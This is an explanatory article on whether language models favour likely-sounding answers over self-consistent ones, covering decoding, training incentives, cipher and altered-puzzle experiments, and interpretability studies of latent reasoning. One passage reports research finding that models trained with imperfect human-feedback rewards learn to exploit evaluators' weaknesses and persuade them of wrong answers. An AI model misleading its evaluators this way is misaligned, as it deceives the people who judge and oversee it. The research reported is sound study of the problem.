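# Whether language models favour plausible answers over searching for the most self-consistent one

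## Two ways a model could arrive at an answer

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, takes in text and continues it one small piece at a time. It could answer a question in two ways. It could write what looks most like an answer, based on the text it learned from. Or it could form several possible answers, check how well each fits with everything else it would claim, and keep the one that fits best. Both methods can produce the same words, so readers can rarely tell from a reply alone which one the model used.

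### How a model produces text

A language model builds text from tokens, which are words or parts of words. Most English tokens are whole words, but other languages are split more finely. Jurafsky and Martin's textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (2026) counts 27 tokens in a German title of 12 words. At each step, the model scores every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities, called the next-token distribution. In the textbook's running example, the text so far is "So long and thanks for", and the probabilities for a toy vocabulary of four words are 0.44 for "all", 0.33 for "the", 0.15 for "your" and 0.08 for "that". The model adds one token to the text, then computes a new distribution for the longer text.

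There is more than one way to pick that token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable one, here "all", so the same input gives the same output every time. Sampling draws at random according to the probabilities, so "the" would turn up about a third of the time. One complete response drawn like this is a sample. A setting, the temperature, controls how random the draw is. The software divides every score $u_i$ by the temperature $\tau$ before turning the scores into probabilities:

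$$p_i = \frac{e^{u_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{u_j/\tau}}$$

A temperature of 1 gives the probabilities above. In Jurafsky and Martin's worked example, the probability of "all" rises to 0.59 at a temperature of 0.5 and to 0.95 at 0.1, where sampling is nearly greedy. At a temperature of 10, the four words are almost equally likely, with probabilities between 0.23 and 0.27.

A language model can answer questions just by predicting the next word. After "Who wrote 'The Origin of Species'?" a good model gives "Charles" a high probability, and after "Charles" it does the same for "Darwin". The training text contains so many questions followed by answers that answers are what Jurafsky and Martin call "high-probability continuations of questions".

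A model can also write out its reasoning before giving a final answer. This reasoning is called a chain of thought, and each token of it becomes part of the text from which the model computes the next one. Reasoning models have had extra training, mostly by reinforcement learning (which rewards good outputs), to write a long chain of thought first. OpenAI released an early one, o1-preview, in September 2024. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) links the use of such intermediate steps to particular gains in mathematics, coding and science. *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening* (2026) points out that many current models no longer go directly from a prompt to a short answer. Many different chains of thought can end in the same answer, so *Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) defines the probability of an answer as the total probability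 of all the chains that lead to it.

### Direct production and comparison

A model could directly write a plausible answer, meaning one it gives a high probability as a continuation of the text, whether or not that answer fits with its other answers. It could also compare answers by forming several candidates, scoring each for fit and keeping the one with the best score. The score could measure how well a candidate fits with, for example, the facts in the question, an explanation the model would give, or its answers to related questions.

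The next-token distribution already scores every candidate, so in a weak sense every model compares candidates. The two hypotheses differ in what the score depends on. Under direct production, the score for "Charles" reflects what tends to follow similar text. Under comparison, it also depends on how consistent "Charles" is with other claims, so changing one of those claims should change the ranking. This comparison could happen inside the network before the first token appears, in a chain of thought, or outside the model in a program that collects many samples and takes a vote.

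The predictions are easier to state for a specific question, such as who made the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic. The correct answer is John Alcock and Arthur Brown, who flew from Newfoundland to Ireland in 1919. Many people would say Charles Lindbergh, but his 1927 flight from New York to Paris was only the first solo one.

If a model compares candidate answers, rewording the question should not change which one it chooses. "Which pilot first crossed the Atlantic without landing?" involves the same facts as the original question, so the answer should be the same. If the model produces its answer directly, the answer can change, because the reworded question is a different text with its own distribution of continuations. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) deals with cases in which a model answers the original question correctly and then fails on an equivalent paraphrase. In *Internal Consistency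 and Self-Feedback in Large Language Models*, Liang, Song and colleagues (2024) give the example of asking a model to count the full stops in a string, where a slight rewording can change the answer significantly.

A harder test is to reverse the question and ask what Alcock and Brown are famous for. The most likely reply is "the first non-stop transatlantic flight", since most texts about them mention it. Under direct production, a model can give this reply just after naming Lindbergh, because it gives each question its own most likely answer. A model that checked its candidate answers against its information about Alcock and Brown should not have named Lindbergh.

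If a model produces an answer directly, repeated samples should follow its probability distribution, so "Lindbergh" with a probability of 0.7 should come up in about seven samples out of ten. If the model compares candidates, the samples should settle on one name whenever one clearly fits best. Repeated sampling is limited evidence for either method, though, because the temperature alone can create both patterns. Greedy decoding "trivially approaches perfect consistency", in the words of *Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate*. Novikova, Anderson and colleagues (2025) warn in *Consistency in Language Models* that a high temperature may inflate inconsistency by forcing out tokens the model would normally avoid.

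The questioner can also ask the model to choose between named candidates, either Lindbergh or the pair Alcock and Brown. If the model had already formed and weighed both answers, the list should change little, though it could still help where the model had missed a candidate. Under direct production, the list adds text that changes the probabilities of the possible answers. The model might then pick a name it would hardly ever have produced unprompted, or favour whichever name comes first.

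These predictions assume that a model uses only one of the two methods. A model could well compare candidate answers in a long chain of thought on a hard problem and answer a trivia question directly.

### Four meanings of "self-consistent"

Researchers use the word "consistency" to mean different things. Novikova and colleagues surveyed work on the topic from 2019 to 2025 and found no agreed definition, and some definitions contradicted one another. At least four meanings are relevant to whether a model produces an answer directly or compares possible answers.

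Self-consistency can mean agreement among repeated samples, as when a model answers the Atlantic question ten times and names Lindbergh each time. Self-consistency decoding, which draws many samples and returns the most common final answer, is named for this agreement.

Another kind of consistency is agreement between an answer and an explanation that the model gives separately. Bartsch, Jorgensen and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Consistency of Large Language Models under Ambiguity*, asked models to continue a number sequence and, in a separate conversation, to state the rule behind it. A model that continues 7, 11, 15 with 19 and elsewhere gives the rule 4x + 3 is consistent. The sequences were deliberately ambiguous. Under a less obvious rule, 15 is also a valid next number, so a model that wrote 15 and then gave 4x + 3 would contradict itself even though neither reply was wrong. Cross-context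 consistency is agreement between answers to related questions in separate conversations. It is closely related to the "hypothetical consistency" of Chen, Phang and colleagues (2023), in *Two Failures of Self-Consistency in the Multi-Step Reasoning of LLMs*, which measures whether a model can predict what it would output in another context.

Another kind of consistency is logical agreement among answers to different questions. A model that puts A to the left of B, and B to the left of C, contradicts itself if it also puts C between A and B. Lin, Tao and colleagues (2025) use this example in *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks*. They asked twelve models to compare pairs of items (which came earlier, which lies further north), drew each answer as an arrow and looked for arrows that run against a single overall order. On one set of twenty items to place in time, the contradictory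 arrows came to 9.5% of the possible maximum for DeepSeek-R1 and 14.7% for OpenAI's o4-mini, both reasoning models of early 2025. A model can also give inconsistent answers to paraphrases. *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* (2021) defines consistency without requiring answers to be true, so a model is inconsistent if it completes "Seinfeld originally aired on" with NBC and "Seinfeld premiered on" with ABC, whichever network is correct.

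The remaining meaning, usually called faithfulness, is agreement between the reasoning a model states and what actually determined its answer. Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, illustrate a failure with an example in which a user asks what 3! (1 × 2 × 3) equals, gives the options 3 and 6, and suggests 3. The model writes "3! = 3", chooses 3 and never mentions the suggestion. Its stated reasoning matches its answer, but the suggestion determined that answer. Parcalabescu and Frank argue that most tests of faithfulness instead measure whether a model's outputs agree with one another. Such agreement is necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient, because different parts of a network could produce the answer and the explanation.

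### Likely, consistent and correct

None of these meanings includes being right. Suppose a model replies to questions about the Atlantic as follows.

| Question | Reply |
|---|---|
| Who made the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic? (ten samples) | Lindbergh, ten times |
| When did Lindbergh fly the Atlantic? | 1927 |
| When did Alcock and Brown fly it non-stop? | 1919 |

The likely answer, "Lindbergh", agrees with every other sample, but it is wrong and contradicts the model's own dates. This model hardly ever writes the correct answer, "Alcock and Brown", which fits those dates. If the last reply were changed to 1929, all the answers would agree with one another, but the first would still be wrong. Lin and colleagues give a more extreme example, a perfectly coherent world in which every country lies at the North Pole and covers one square metre.

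Real models do repeat misconceptions in this way. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, asked two models 99 trivia questions, then sampled three more answers to each. One model made nine errors and repeated four of them in all three extra answers. The other made eight errors and repeated two of them in all three. These are small numbers, but Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, also found such cases, which they call "self-consistent errors". They count an error as self-consistent only if all fifteen samples mean the same as the wrong answer from greedy decoding.

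*Wrong and More Confident* (2026) reports a similar result from a much larger experiment, in which 38 models each worked through graduate economics problems five times. When the models gave no explanation, they answered 55% of the unaltered problems correctly, and the stability of their answers over the five rounds was 0.86, where 1 means no change. Adding a red herring to the problem cut accuracy to 44% but left stability almost the same, at 0.87. This suggests that the models settled on wrong answers about as consistently as on right ones.

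Consistency might be a bad sign in some settings. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) examined 440 pairings of a model with a medical concept. It found that, among models with the same benchmark performance, those that applied concepts more consistently across related prompts were more vulnerable to mistakes. The pattern appears between models and not within a single one, so some other difference between the models could explain it.

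Consistency is some evidence that an answer is right. Correct samples tend to cluster together while incorrect ones scatter, according to *The Consistency Hypothesis in Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models* (2025). Liang and colleagues propose the stronger hypothesis that "Consistency Is (Almost) Correctness". The trivia study supports a weaker version. Agreement with the three extra answers scored 0.77 for one model and 0.79 for the other as a predictor of whether an answer was right, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

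### Why consistent answers do not prove comparison

Greedy decoding is the simplest counterexample, because it returns the same text every time even if the model never evaluated a second candidate.

A model with a stable bias can pass several consistency checks without comparing possible answers. Suppose a model links any mention of "first" and "Atlantic flight" to Lindbergh because he is much more famous than Alcock and Brown. It names him under every wording and in nearly every sample, and when asked whether anybody flew the route non-stop before him, it answers no. Only a question that the bias does not reach, such as the date of Alcock and Brown's flight, would expose the error. Training text can also make a model's answers consistent without such a comparison. People often check what they write, so a model that merely reproduces likely text will inherit some of their coherence.

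Bartsch and colleagues asked three OpenAI models to continue number sequences and, in separate conversations, to give the rule behind them. The continuation matched the rule in 67% of cases for the weakest model and 82% for the strongest, GPT-4. If the models had picked at random among valid answers, the figures would have been about 9% and 15%. Because the conversations were separate, no model could compare its two answers. A model might have worked out a rule silently both times, but a standing preference for certain rules would give the same result. Some prompts asked for a matching pair of answers and others told the model to choose at random when several rules fit, but neither instruction changed the rate much. A fixed preference explains this more easily than a search for matching answers.

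Inconsistent answers don't prove that a model produced them directly, either. Without some form of memory, a model can't access in one conversation what it wrote in another, so it can compare candidate answers carefully in each and still contradict itself between them. A better test is to change one of the claims that a candidate answer would have to fit, keep the rest of the question the same, and see whether the model's answer changes.

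## Why training favours likely-sounding answers

Developers train a language model in stages. Pretraining teaches the network to predict a very large body of text, producing a base model that can continue text but has not been specifically trained as an assistant. Post-training then teaches the model to answer questions usefully, mostly by rewarding some outputs over others. Each stage scores the model differently, and the usual scores do not measure whether its answers agree with one another.

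### Pretraining rewards probable text

During pretraining, the model predicts each token of a real text from the tokens before it. The training program then adjusts the network so that the real token becomes more probable. The quantity it tries to reduce is the cross-entropy loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(\hat{p}) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}\left[-\log \hat{p}(x)\right]$$

Here $x$ is a text from the training distribution $p$, and $\hat{p}(x)$ is the probability the model gives it. A text with a probability of 0.5 adds about 0.7 to the loss, and one with a probability of 0.01 adds about 4.6. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out that the training texts have no labels marking statements as true or false. If many of them wrongly credit Lindbergh with the first non-stop Atlantic flight, the model lowers its loss by predicting his name.

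The loss doesn't compare the answer to one question with the answer to another, but a model can learn consistency from coherent text. An encyclopedia that dates Alcock and Brown's nonstop flight across the Atlantic to 1919 will rarely call a 1927 flight the first, and a model that predicts encyclopedias well has to reproduce that consistency. For most questions, the likely answer is therefore also the one that fits with everything else. The likely answer differs from the consistent one when a fact rarely appears in the training text, when a popular mistake appears more often than the fact, or when a question resembles a more common one.

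Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that pretraining would lead to plausible errors even if every training text were true. They asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different plausible dates (3 July, 15 June and 1 January), but his birthday is in the autumn.

Their argument ties writing true statements to recognising them. Take a test list in which half the statements are valid and half are random errors, and sort it using the model's own probabilities. A statement counts as valid if its probability is above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, where $|\mathcal{E}|$ is the number of possible errors. The proof shows that the rate at which the model writes errors, $\text{err}$, is at least roughly twice the rate at which this sorting goes wrong, $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ (the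 letters stand for "Is-It-Valid"):

$$\text{err} \geq 2 \cdot \text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} - \delta$$

$|\mathcal{V}|$ is the number of valid statements. The last term, $\delta$, measures miscalibration, which is the gap between how often the model's own text has a probability above the threshold and how often real text does. Pretraining tends to make $\delta$ small, because if there were a gap, scaling the probabilities above the threshold up or down would reduce the loss.

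As an example of the formula, suppose a person's birthday appears nowhere in the training text, and the model gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. That is just below the threshold of 1/364, so every date counts as an error, including the true one. The true date makes up half the test list, so the sorting is wrong half the time. The gap $\delta$ is zero, and the bound comes to 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%. The model actually writes a wrong date 364 times out of 365, which is also 99.7%.

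Facts that appear only once in the training text are almost as hard. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect a base model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. It would seldom get Einstein's wrong, since many texts repeat it.

The proof applies to any model that fits the distribution of text well, whatever its method, so it cannot show whether a model compares candidate answers. Comparing them could help with the Atlantic flight, where the 1919 date rules out Lindbergh, but not with a stranger's birthday, because all 365 dates fit equally well with everything else the model has learned.

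The proof also does not show that errors are unavoidable. A program could avoid them entirely by answering questions from a fixed list, using a calculator for arithmetic, and returning "I don't know" for everything else. But it would be a very poor model of text, and pretraining rewards fitting text.

### Marking schemes that reward guessing

Post-training could teach a model to say "I don't know" when it has no good answer. Kalai and colleagues argue that the tests developers use to compare models discourage this. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that is 20% sure of an answer then scores 0.2 points on average by guessing and 0 by saying "I don't know", so it should always guess if it is to maximise its score.

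If a wrong answer loses a point, a guess with a 20% chance of being right scores 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 on average, so abstaining is better. With a confidence of $c$ and a penalty of $k$, a guess scores $c - (1-c)k$ on average. A penalty of 1 makes guessing worthwhile only above 50% confidence, and a penalty of 9 only above 90%. The paper proposes stating such a threshold in the instructions for each question. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks it examined marked answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know".

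OpenAI gives an example from SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The last column below applies a penalty of one point per wrong answer to the published figures.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Score per 100 questions with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | −51 |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | −4 |

The older o4-mini scores slightly higher on accuracy alone but far lower with the penalty. A model that never answered would score 0 under the penalty, which is better than both. The two models differ in more than their willingness to guess, so the table illustrates the incentive but doesn't prove that it caused the errors.

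Marking answers by accuracy rewards the best guess, so a model has no reason to withhold an answer when none of the candidates fits. This doesn't favour answering without comparing candidates, because a model that weighed several might well guess better than one that didn't.

It also marks each question separately, so contradictions are not penalised. A model that names Lindbergh as the first to fly the Atlantic non-stop, but correctly dates Alcock and Brown's non-stop flight to 1919, gets one of the two questions right. If it changed the date to 1929, after Lindbergh's flight, its answers would agree but both would be wrong.

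### Human approval and checkable answers

Much post-training relies on people's judgements of a model's responses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a second model learns to predict these judgements, and training rewards the first model for responses with high predicted ratings. Raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, according to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), and the second model learns to predict higher ratings for them. A plausible invention can then get a higher predicted rating than an honest "I'm not sure".

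*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) concluded that a model trained with imperfect rewards can learn to exploit evaluators' weaknesses and persuade them even when it is wrong. For comparison, the researchers also trained models directly on correctness, rewarding answers to questions only if they were right and computer programs only if they passed every test. Correctness went up, but human approval rose only slightly or fell. On the question-answering task, this training did not improve the explanations, and evaluators who found them unconvincing tended to mark themselves as unsure.

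So rewarding approval can favour a persuasive wrong answer and deny credit to a correct one that is poorly explained. Neither reward in this experiment was directly based on whether the answer agreed with the model's other claims. A rater might notice a contradiction within one response, but could not see one between separate conversations.

Reasoning models complicate this account, because their developers train them largely on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming. On these tasks, training rewards a likely-sounding answer only if it is also correct. Trying several approaches and checking them can improve the chance of a correct answer, so this training might well encourage models to compare approaches. When asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. DeepSeek-R1, the company's reasoning model, spells the word out letter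 by letter and gets 1. Kalai and colleagues use these results to show that some errors occur because a model is poorly suited to a task, and that reasoning can overcome this.

A reward for correct final answers gives all wrong answers the same score, and it applies only where someone can check the result. Developers can also train a model on agreement among its own answers, which rewards consistency directly but can reinforce a mistake those answers share.

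### Ciphers with improbable solutions

If pretraining gives models a lasting bias towards probable text, that bias should appear even in tasks where probability is irrelevant. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) tested this with simple ciphers on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, OpenAI models that predate the reasoning models. The best-known cipher, rot-13, replaces each letter with the one 13 places further along the alphabet. Decoding it means shifting every letter back, which is equally easy whatever the message.

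The researchers began with 100 sentences from a news site, such as "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" To make less probable versions, they replaced some words with unlikely ones of the same length, giving "Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?" They then shuffled the words in these versions to make a third set, which was even less probable. GPT-4 decoded 51% of the most probable sentences correctly and 13% of the least probable ones. The encoded messages were about equally probable in all three sets, which suggests that the output's probability caused the difference in accuracy.

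The researchers had predicted this from Bayes' rule. Choosing the most probable output for a given input is equivalent to choosing the output that maximises

$$P(\text{input} \mid \text{output}) \times P(\text{output})$$

The first factor measures how well a decoded sentence matches the cipher text, and the second measures how common the sentence is in general. If the model had learned the cipher perfectly, only one sentence would match and the second factor wouldn't matter. When it has learned the cipher imperfectly, several sentences remain possible, and the second factor favours the common ones. McCoy and colleagues suggest only that the network should behave as though it computed the two factors separately, not that it actually does.

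In a further test, the researchers predicted the exact mistakes the models would make. They changed one word in each sentence to a similar but implausible one, such as "Are they now building a bridge of their owl?" Both models wrote the more natural sentence more often than the correct one, and GPT-4 changed "owl" to "own". Encoding the answer again would have exposed this error, since "owl" becomes "bjy" in rot-13 and "own" becomes "bja". With rarer ciphers, GPT-4's answers were sometimes unrelated to the message. It decoded one sentence about working with others as "We are what we repeatedly do", a saying often credited to Aristotle.

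The experiment shows that whatever process chose the word gave too much weight to how natural the sentence sounded and too little to the letters in the input. GPT-4 may still have considered "owl". McCoy and colleagues note that the same tendency can be useful because it lets a model correct a typing error.

Training for reasoning reduced the effect but did not remove it. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning…*, repeated several of the tests on the early reasoning model o1-preview. Its accuracy on the cipher task ranged from 47% for the least probable sentences to 92% for the most probable. It also tended to use more reasoning tokens on the improbable ones. On easier tasks the accuracy gap could vanish. The model formed acronyms from first letters with 100% accuracy, and from second letters, a much rarer task, with 99.9%.

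McCoy and colleagues suggest two possible sources of the remaining bias. The model might favour probable text while writing its reasoning. Or, if it considers several lines of reasoning and picks one, it might prefer those that end in a probable answer because they seem more plausible. The researchers couldn't tell which explanation was right because OpenAI kept the reasoning hidden. The second would mean that a model can compare candidates and still lean towards the likely-sounding one.

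More recently, Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026), in *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, tested three small models on ciphers made of random letters and measured the probability each model assigned to each of the 26 possible shifts. Because the letters were random, no shift had better support than another, yet all three models clearly favoured some shifts. The larger of two Gemma models from Google strongly favoured one, perhaps because the traditional Caesar cipher uses a shift of 3. The experiment shows which answers small models favour when they have no evidence, but it did not test how readily current large models would override evidence they do have.

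### Familiar puzzles with altered texts

Altered puzzles change a claim that the answer has to fit, which makes them close to a direct test of comparison.

Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025), in *PHANTOM RECALL*, took 25 well-known puzzles and wrote 149 variations, each with a different answer from the original. In one variation, a dog crosses a river without using the bridge or getting its fur wet. The familiar explanation is that the river has frozen, but this version is set on a hot, rainy day, which rules out ice. The intended answer is that the dog is bald.

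The models did almost perfectly on the original puzzles and much worse on the altered ones. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 got 59.7% of the altered puzzles right, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro got 58.4%, and GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that answers without long reasoning, got 29.5%. The wrong answers include every kind of mistake, such as over-complicated solutions as well as recalled ones. Since the familiar answer is always wrong in the altered puzzles, o3 gave it at most about 40% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro 42% and GPT-4o 70%.

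Long reasoning seems to help. o3 solved 48 altered puzzles that GPT-4o did not, and GPT-4o solved only three that o3 did not, though the models differ in other respects too. Prompting five smaller open models not to make assumptions or use outside knowledge, among other prohibitions, raised their accuracy by 5 to 10 percentage points. At least some of the errors appear to have come from material the models had added to the puzzles themselves.

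The way researchers choose their puzzles can inflate the failure rate. For *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025), people edited famous puzzles until the solution became trivial. They had instructions to check that large models still gave the original solution, and to try again if the models didn't. In one example, Gemini gave the original answer, 10, to an edited puzzle about 100 lockers. Puzzles selected this way show that the error exists, but not how common it is among altered puzzles in general.

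Newer models make similar mistakes. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) used the Monty Hall problem, in which a contestant picks one of three doors, the host opens another door with no prize behind it, and the contestant does better by switching to the last one. When the researchers altered the problem so that switching was the wrong choice, several models still recommended it. Performance also fell by more than 20% on average when the researchers disguised classic probability paradoxes without changing the reasoning needed to solve them, which shows how much the models depended on recognising the wording. Models running without a chain of thought did worst.

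A long chain of thought does not always prevent the error. In Fibonacci's rabbit puzzle, a pair of rabbits multiplies month by month. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (2025) describes a version in which the pair is "permanently infertile", so the population never grows. A model without extended reasoning answered correctly. A reasoning model's chain of thought included the correct, literal reading but labelled it trivial. The model then treated the infertility as temporary and returned to the familiar sequence.

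## What a model weighs up when it answers at once

In the rabbit puzzle, the chain of thought showed that the model had considered the right reading but did not choose it. A model that answers at once leaves no such record, and any comparison of candidate answers has to happen inside the network.

The network is a stack of layers. It represents each token as a long list of numbers, called activations, which passes through the layers once. Each layer adjusts a token's activations using those of that token and earlier ones. The network then computes the next-token distribution from the last token's final activations. Researchers can study this process from outside, by checking whether the answers look as if the model weighed alternatives, or from inside, by reading and altering the activations.

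### Number sequences with more than one right answer

A choice between candidates is easier to see when a question has several right answers. The sequence 2, 4 can continue with 6, if each number is two more than the last, or with 8, if each is double. Bartsch and colleagues tested models on sequences of this kind, using greedy decoding, and found that the numbers the models gave matched the rules they stated separately far more often than chance would predict. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the middle one of the three models, the rate was 75%, compared with 10% by chance. But a fixed preference for adding over doubling could produce such matches without the model ever considering 8.

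The researchers also showed each model its own number and rule and asked whether they matched. The two weaker models answered yes too often, and GPT-4 didn't answer yes often enough. A model that had silently checked its number against a rule before answering should also be good at that check when asked to do it directly, so this result counts somewhat against the idea that the models check silently.

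Another test looked for the answers the model did not give. If a model writes 6 after 2, 4 but has also worked out that 8 is valid, it should give 8 a higher probability than any wrong number. For a sequence $S$ and a valid continuation $c'$ that the model did not choose, the test requires

$$P(c' \mid S) > P(z \mid S) \quad \text{for every invalid continuation } z$$

Bartsch and colleagues could run this test only on text-davinci-003, the weakest of the three models, because OpenAI did not release token probabilities for the other two. The valid alternatives almost always passed. When the researchers made the question about the rule multiple choice, the alternatives passed at most 30% of the time, perhaps because a second rule is harder to work out than a second number.

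The researchers took the result for numbers as evidence that even a consistent model computes several possible answers. But a typical valid alternative had a log probability of only about −13.8, and a typical wrong number about −20.7. If these are natural logarithms, the probabilities are about one in a million and one in a billion. The network did separate valid numbers from invalid ones, but its output put nearly all the probability on one number. The researchers also could not rule out that some numbers were more common in the training text.

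Even when models were told to list every valid answer, the best one found only 41% of the possible next numbers, and the best one on rules found 49% of the possible rules.

### Scoring several candidates at once

A model may need very little computation to rank 8 above 7, since its final layer scores every token in the vocabulary in one step. Working something out about each candidate and then comparing the results is harder.

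An informal experiment tried this on GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo, two OpenAI models that are now old. Each item on a list paired a position with some shuffled digits, and the model had to name the item with the largest digit at its stated position, counting from 0:

- A. (0, [2, 3, 1])
- B. (2, [1, 2, 3])
- C. (1, [3, 1, 2])

The digits to compare are 2, 3 and 1, so the answer is B. In one condition, the model explained its work before answering. In another, it read the instructions and then the list, and replied with only a letter. In the hardest condition, the list came first, so the model had no instructions to apply while reading the items and had to do everything from memory over the last few tokens.

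GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-3.5 Turbo both did best when they wrote out their work. When they could give only a letter, GPT-4 Turbo had some success if the instructions came before the list, and GPT-3.5 Turbo had none. Both failed when the list came first. However, GPT-4 Turbo did nearly as badly when it only had to look up the digit for a single item from memory, so it may have failed at the lookup, before comparing anything.

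The order of the prompt matters because the network applies the same weights, the numbers fixed in training that determine what each layer does, at every position in the text. If the task comes first, the model can compute A's digit while processing A and B's digit while processing B, and then only has to find the largest at a later position. At a single position, however, the activations pass through each layer only once, so scoring ten candidates in parallel there would require ten copies of the scoring circuit, each with its own weights. Training could produce these copies, but they would be hard to learn.

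The same argument applies to the question of who first flew the Atlantic non-stop. If the question lists Lindbergh and the pair Alcock and Brown, the network can assess each candidate where the text names them. Without the list, it would have to retrieve both candidates and check the dates of their flights within the last few tokens of the question.

### Unspoken steps in newer models

Newer models can do more without writing anything down. In July 2026, Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which examined Claude Sonnet 4.5 and related models from late 2025. The researchers developed a way of reading activations called the Jacobian lens. It starts from an average:

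$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the activations at layer $\ell$ and position $t$, and $h_{\text{final},t'}$ is the final-layer activations at the same position or a later one. The derivative measures how much a small change at layer $\ell$ changes the final layer. The researchers averaged it over many positions in a thousand prompts. Applying the lens to the activations at one point gives a ranked list of words that the model is disposed to write, immediately or later.

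Given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model answers 8 without mentioning a spider, but the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers. When the researchers swapped the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed to 6. They repeated this on 50 questions with an unstated middle step. The swap produced the matching new answer in 54% of cases for Haiku 4.5, the smallest model, and in 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

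To test whether the pattern for "ant" already contains a trace of "6", the researchers compared swapping the middle step with swapping the answer. Swapping the middle step took effect about 17% earlier in the network, which suggests that the model uses this step before computing the answer. Longer chains also occur. When Opus 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21, then 42, then 49 in successively later layers.

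So an answer given at once can depend on a claim that the model never writes. We would expect this from a model that fits its answers to its other claims. But working forward from "spider" to "8" involves only one candidate at each step, so the network does not need to compare 8 with 6.

The exchange also contradicted the prompt, which still described an animal that spins webs. Ants do not spin webs, but the model answered 6. If the later layers checked the animal against the description, they might have restored the spider. However, the test made it hard for such a check to succeed, because the researchers maintained the exchange at every position and would have overwritten a correction.

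In another test, the model had to repeat or switch its previous choice between A and B, depending on whether the last outcome had made it "happy" or "sad". The prompt named both strategies, but by the end of the prompt only the appropriate one was strong in the lens. Swapping the patterns for the two strategies reversed the choice. The model had evidently selected one of the two options before writing anything, but it could have done so with a simple rule linking "sad" to "switch", without scoring either option.

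Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary of the same research, reports that the lens can find a few dozen concepts at one time, which account for less than a tenth of the network's activity. When the researchers removed the most active ones throughout the text, multi-step reasoning fell almost to zero. The model could still speak fluently, recall simple facts and answer multiple-choice questions about as well as before. The model can therefore make at least some choices between listed answers without this silent step-by-step reasoning.

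Some checks for consistency do not need it either. The researchers inserted a French sentence into a Spanish passage and asked the model whether the passage changed language. The model still detected the change after they replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the patterns that the lens reads, although the same replacement made it name French as the language of the passage. So a network can detect a mismatch by one route and produce an answer by another that does not use that information.

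### Rhymes chosen before the line

Rhyming couplets are a good test of whether a model considers an answer ahead of time, because the second line has to end with a word that both rhymes with the first line and fits the words before it. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024, continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". It could have improvised and looked for a rhyme only at the end, or picked "rabbit" first and written towards it.

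Researchers at Anthropic found signs of planning in 2025, and Jacopin (2026) reviewed their evidence in *Planning or Improvisation?* before testing it on other models. The Anthropic researchers had broken a model's activations down into features, which are patterns that each correspond to a recognisable concept. Features for both "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line of a poem. Suppressing both and adding a feature for "green" changed the last word only if the researchers did it at the line break. In 25 other poems, adding a feature for a chosen word made the line end in that word 70% of the time.

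"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" found evidence that the model planned words in advance in only about half of the poems examined. The tools may have missed some planned words, or the model may not always plan.

This is unusually direct evidence that a model holds two candidates before it answers, but weaker evidence that it compares them for fit. "Rabbit" rhymes with "grab it" and fits the mention of a carrot, so the model could choose it because both cues favour it, without trying out a line for each word. Another result casts doubt on whether the model checks its planned word thoroughly. When the first line ended in "light" and the researchers added the feature for "green", the model wrote a line ending in "green" and lost the rhyme. A model that kept testing its planned word against the first line should have dropped "green", unless the added feature was too strong to override.

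Work on openly available models has given mixed results. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports evidence of implicit planning in 23 such models with 1 to 32 billion parameters (numbers set in training). Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, use a stricter standard, under which a model plans only if an internal representation of a later word causes the model both to write that word and to choose earlier words that fit it.

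One test of whether models plan ahead uses short phrases. After "Someone who handles financial records is", the model should write "an", because "accountant" comes next. The smallest models in Alibaba's Qwen3 family always wrote "a" in such sentences, while the 14-billion-parameter version wrote "an" in more than 80% of the cases that needed it. Switching off its features for the coming noun made it worse at those cases, so its choice of article depended on a noun it had not yet written.

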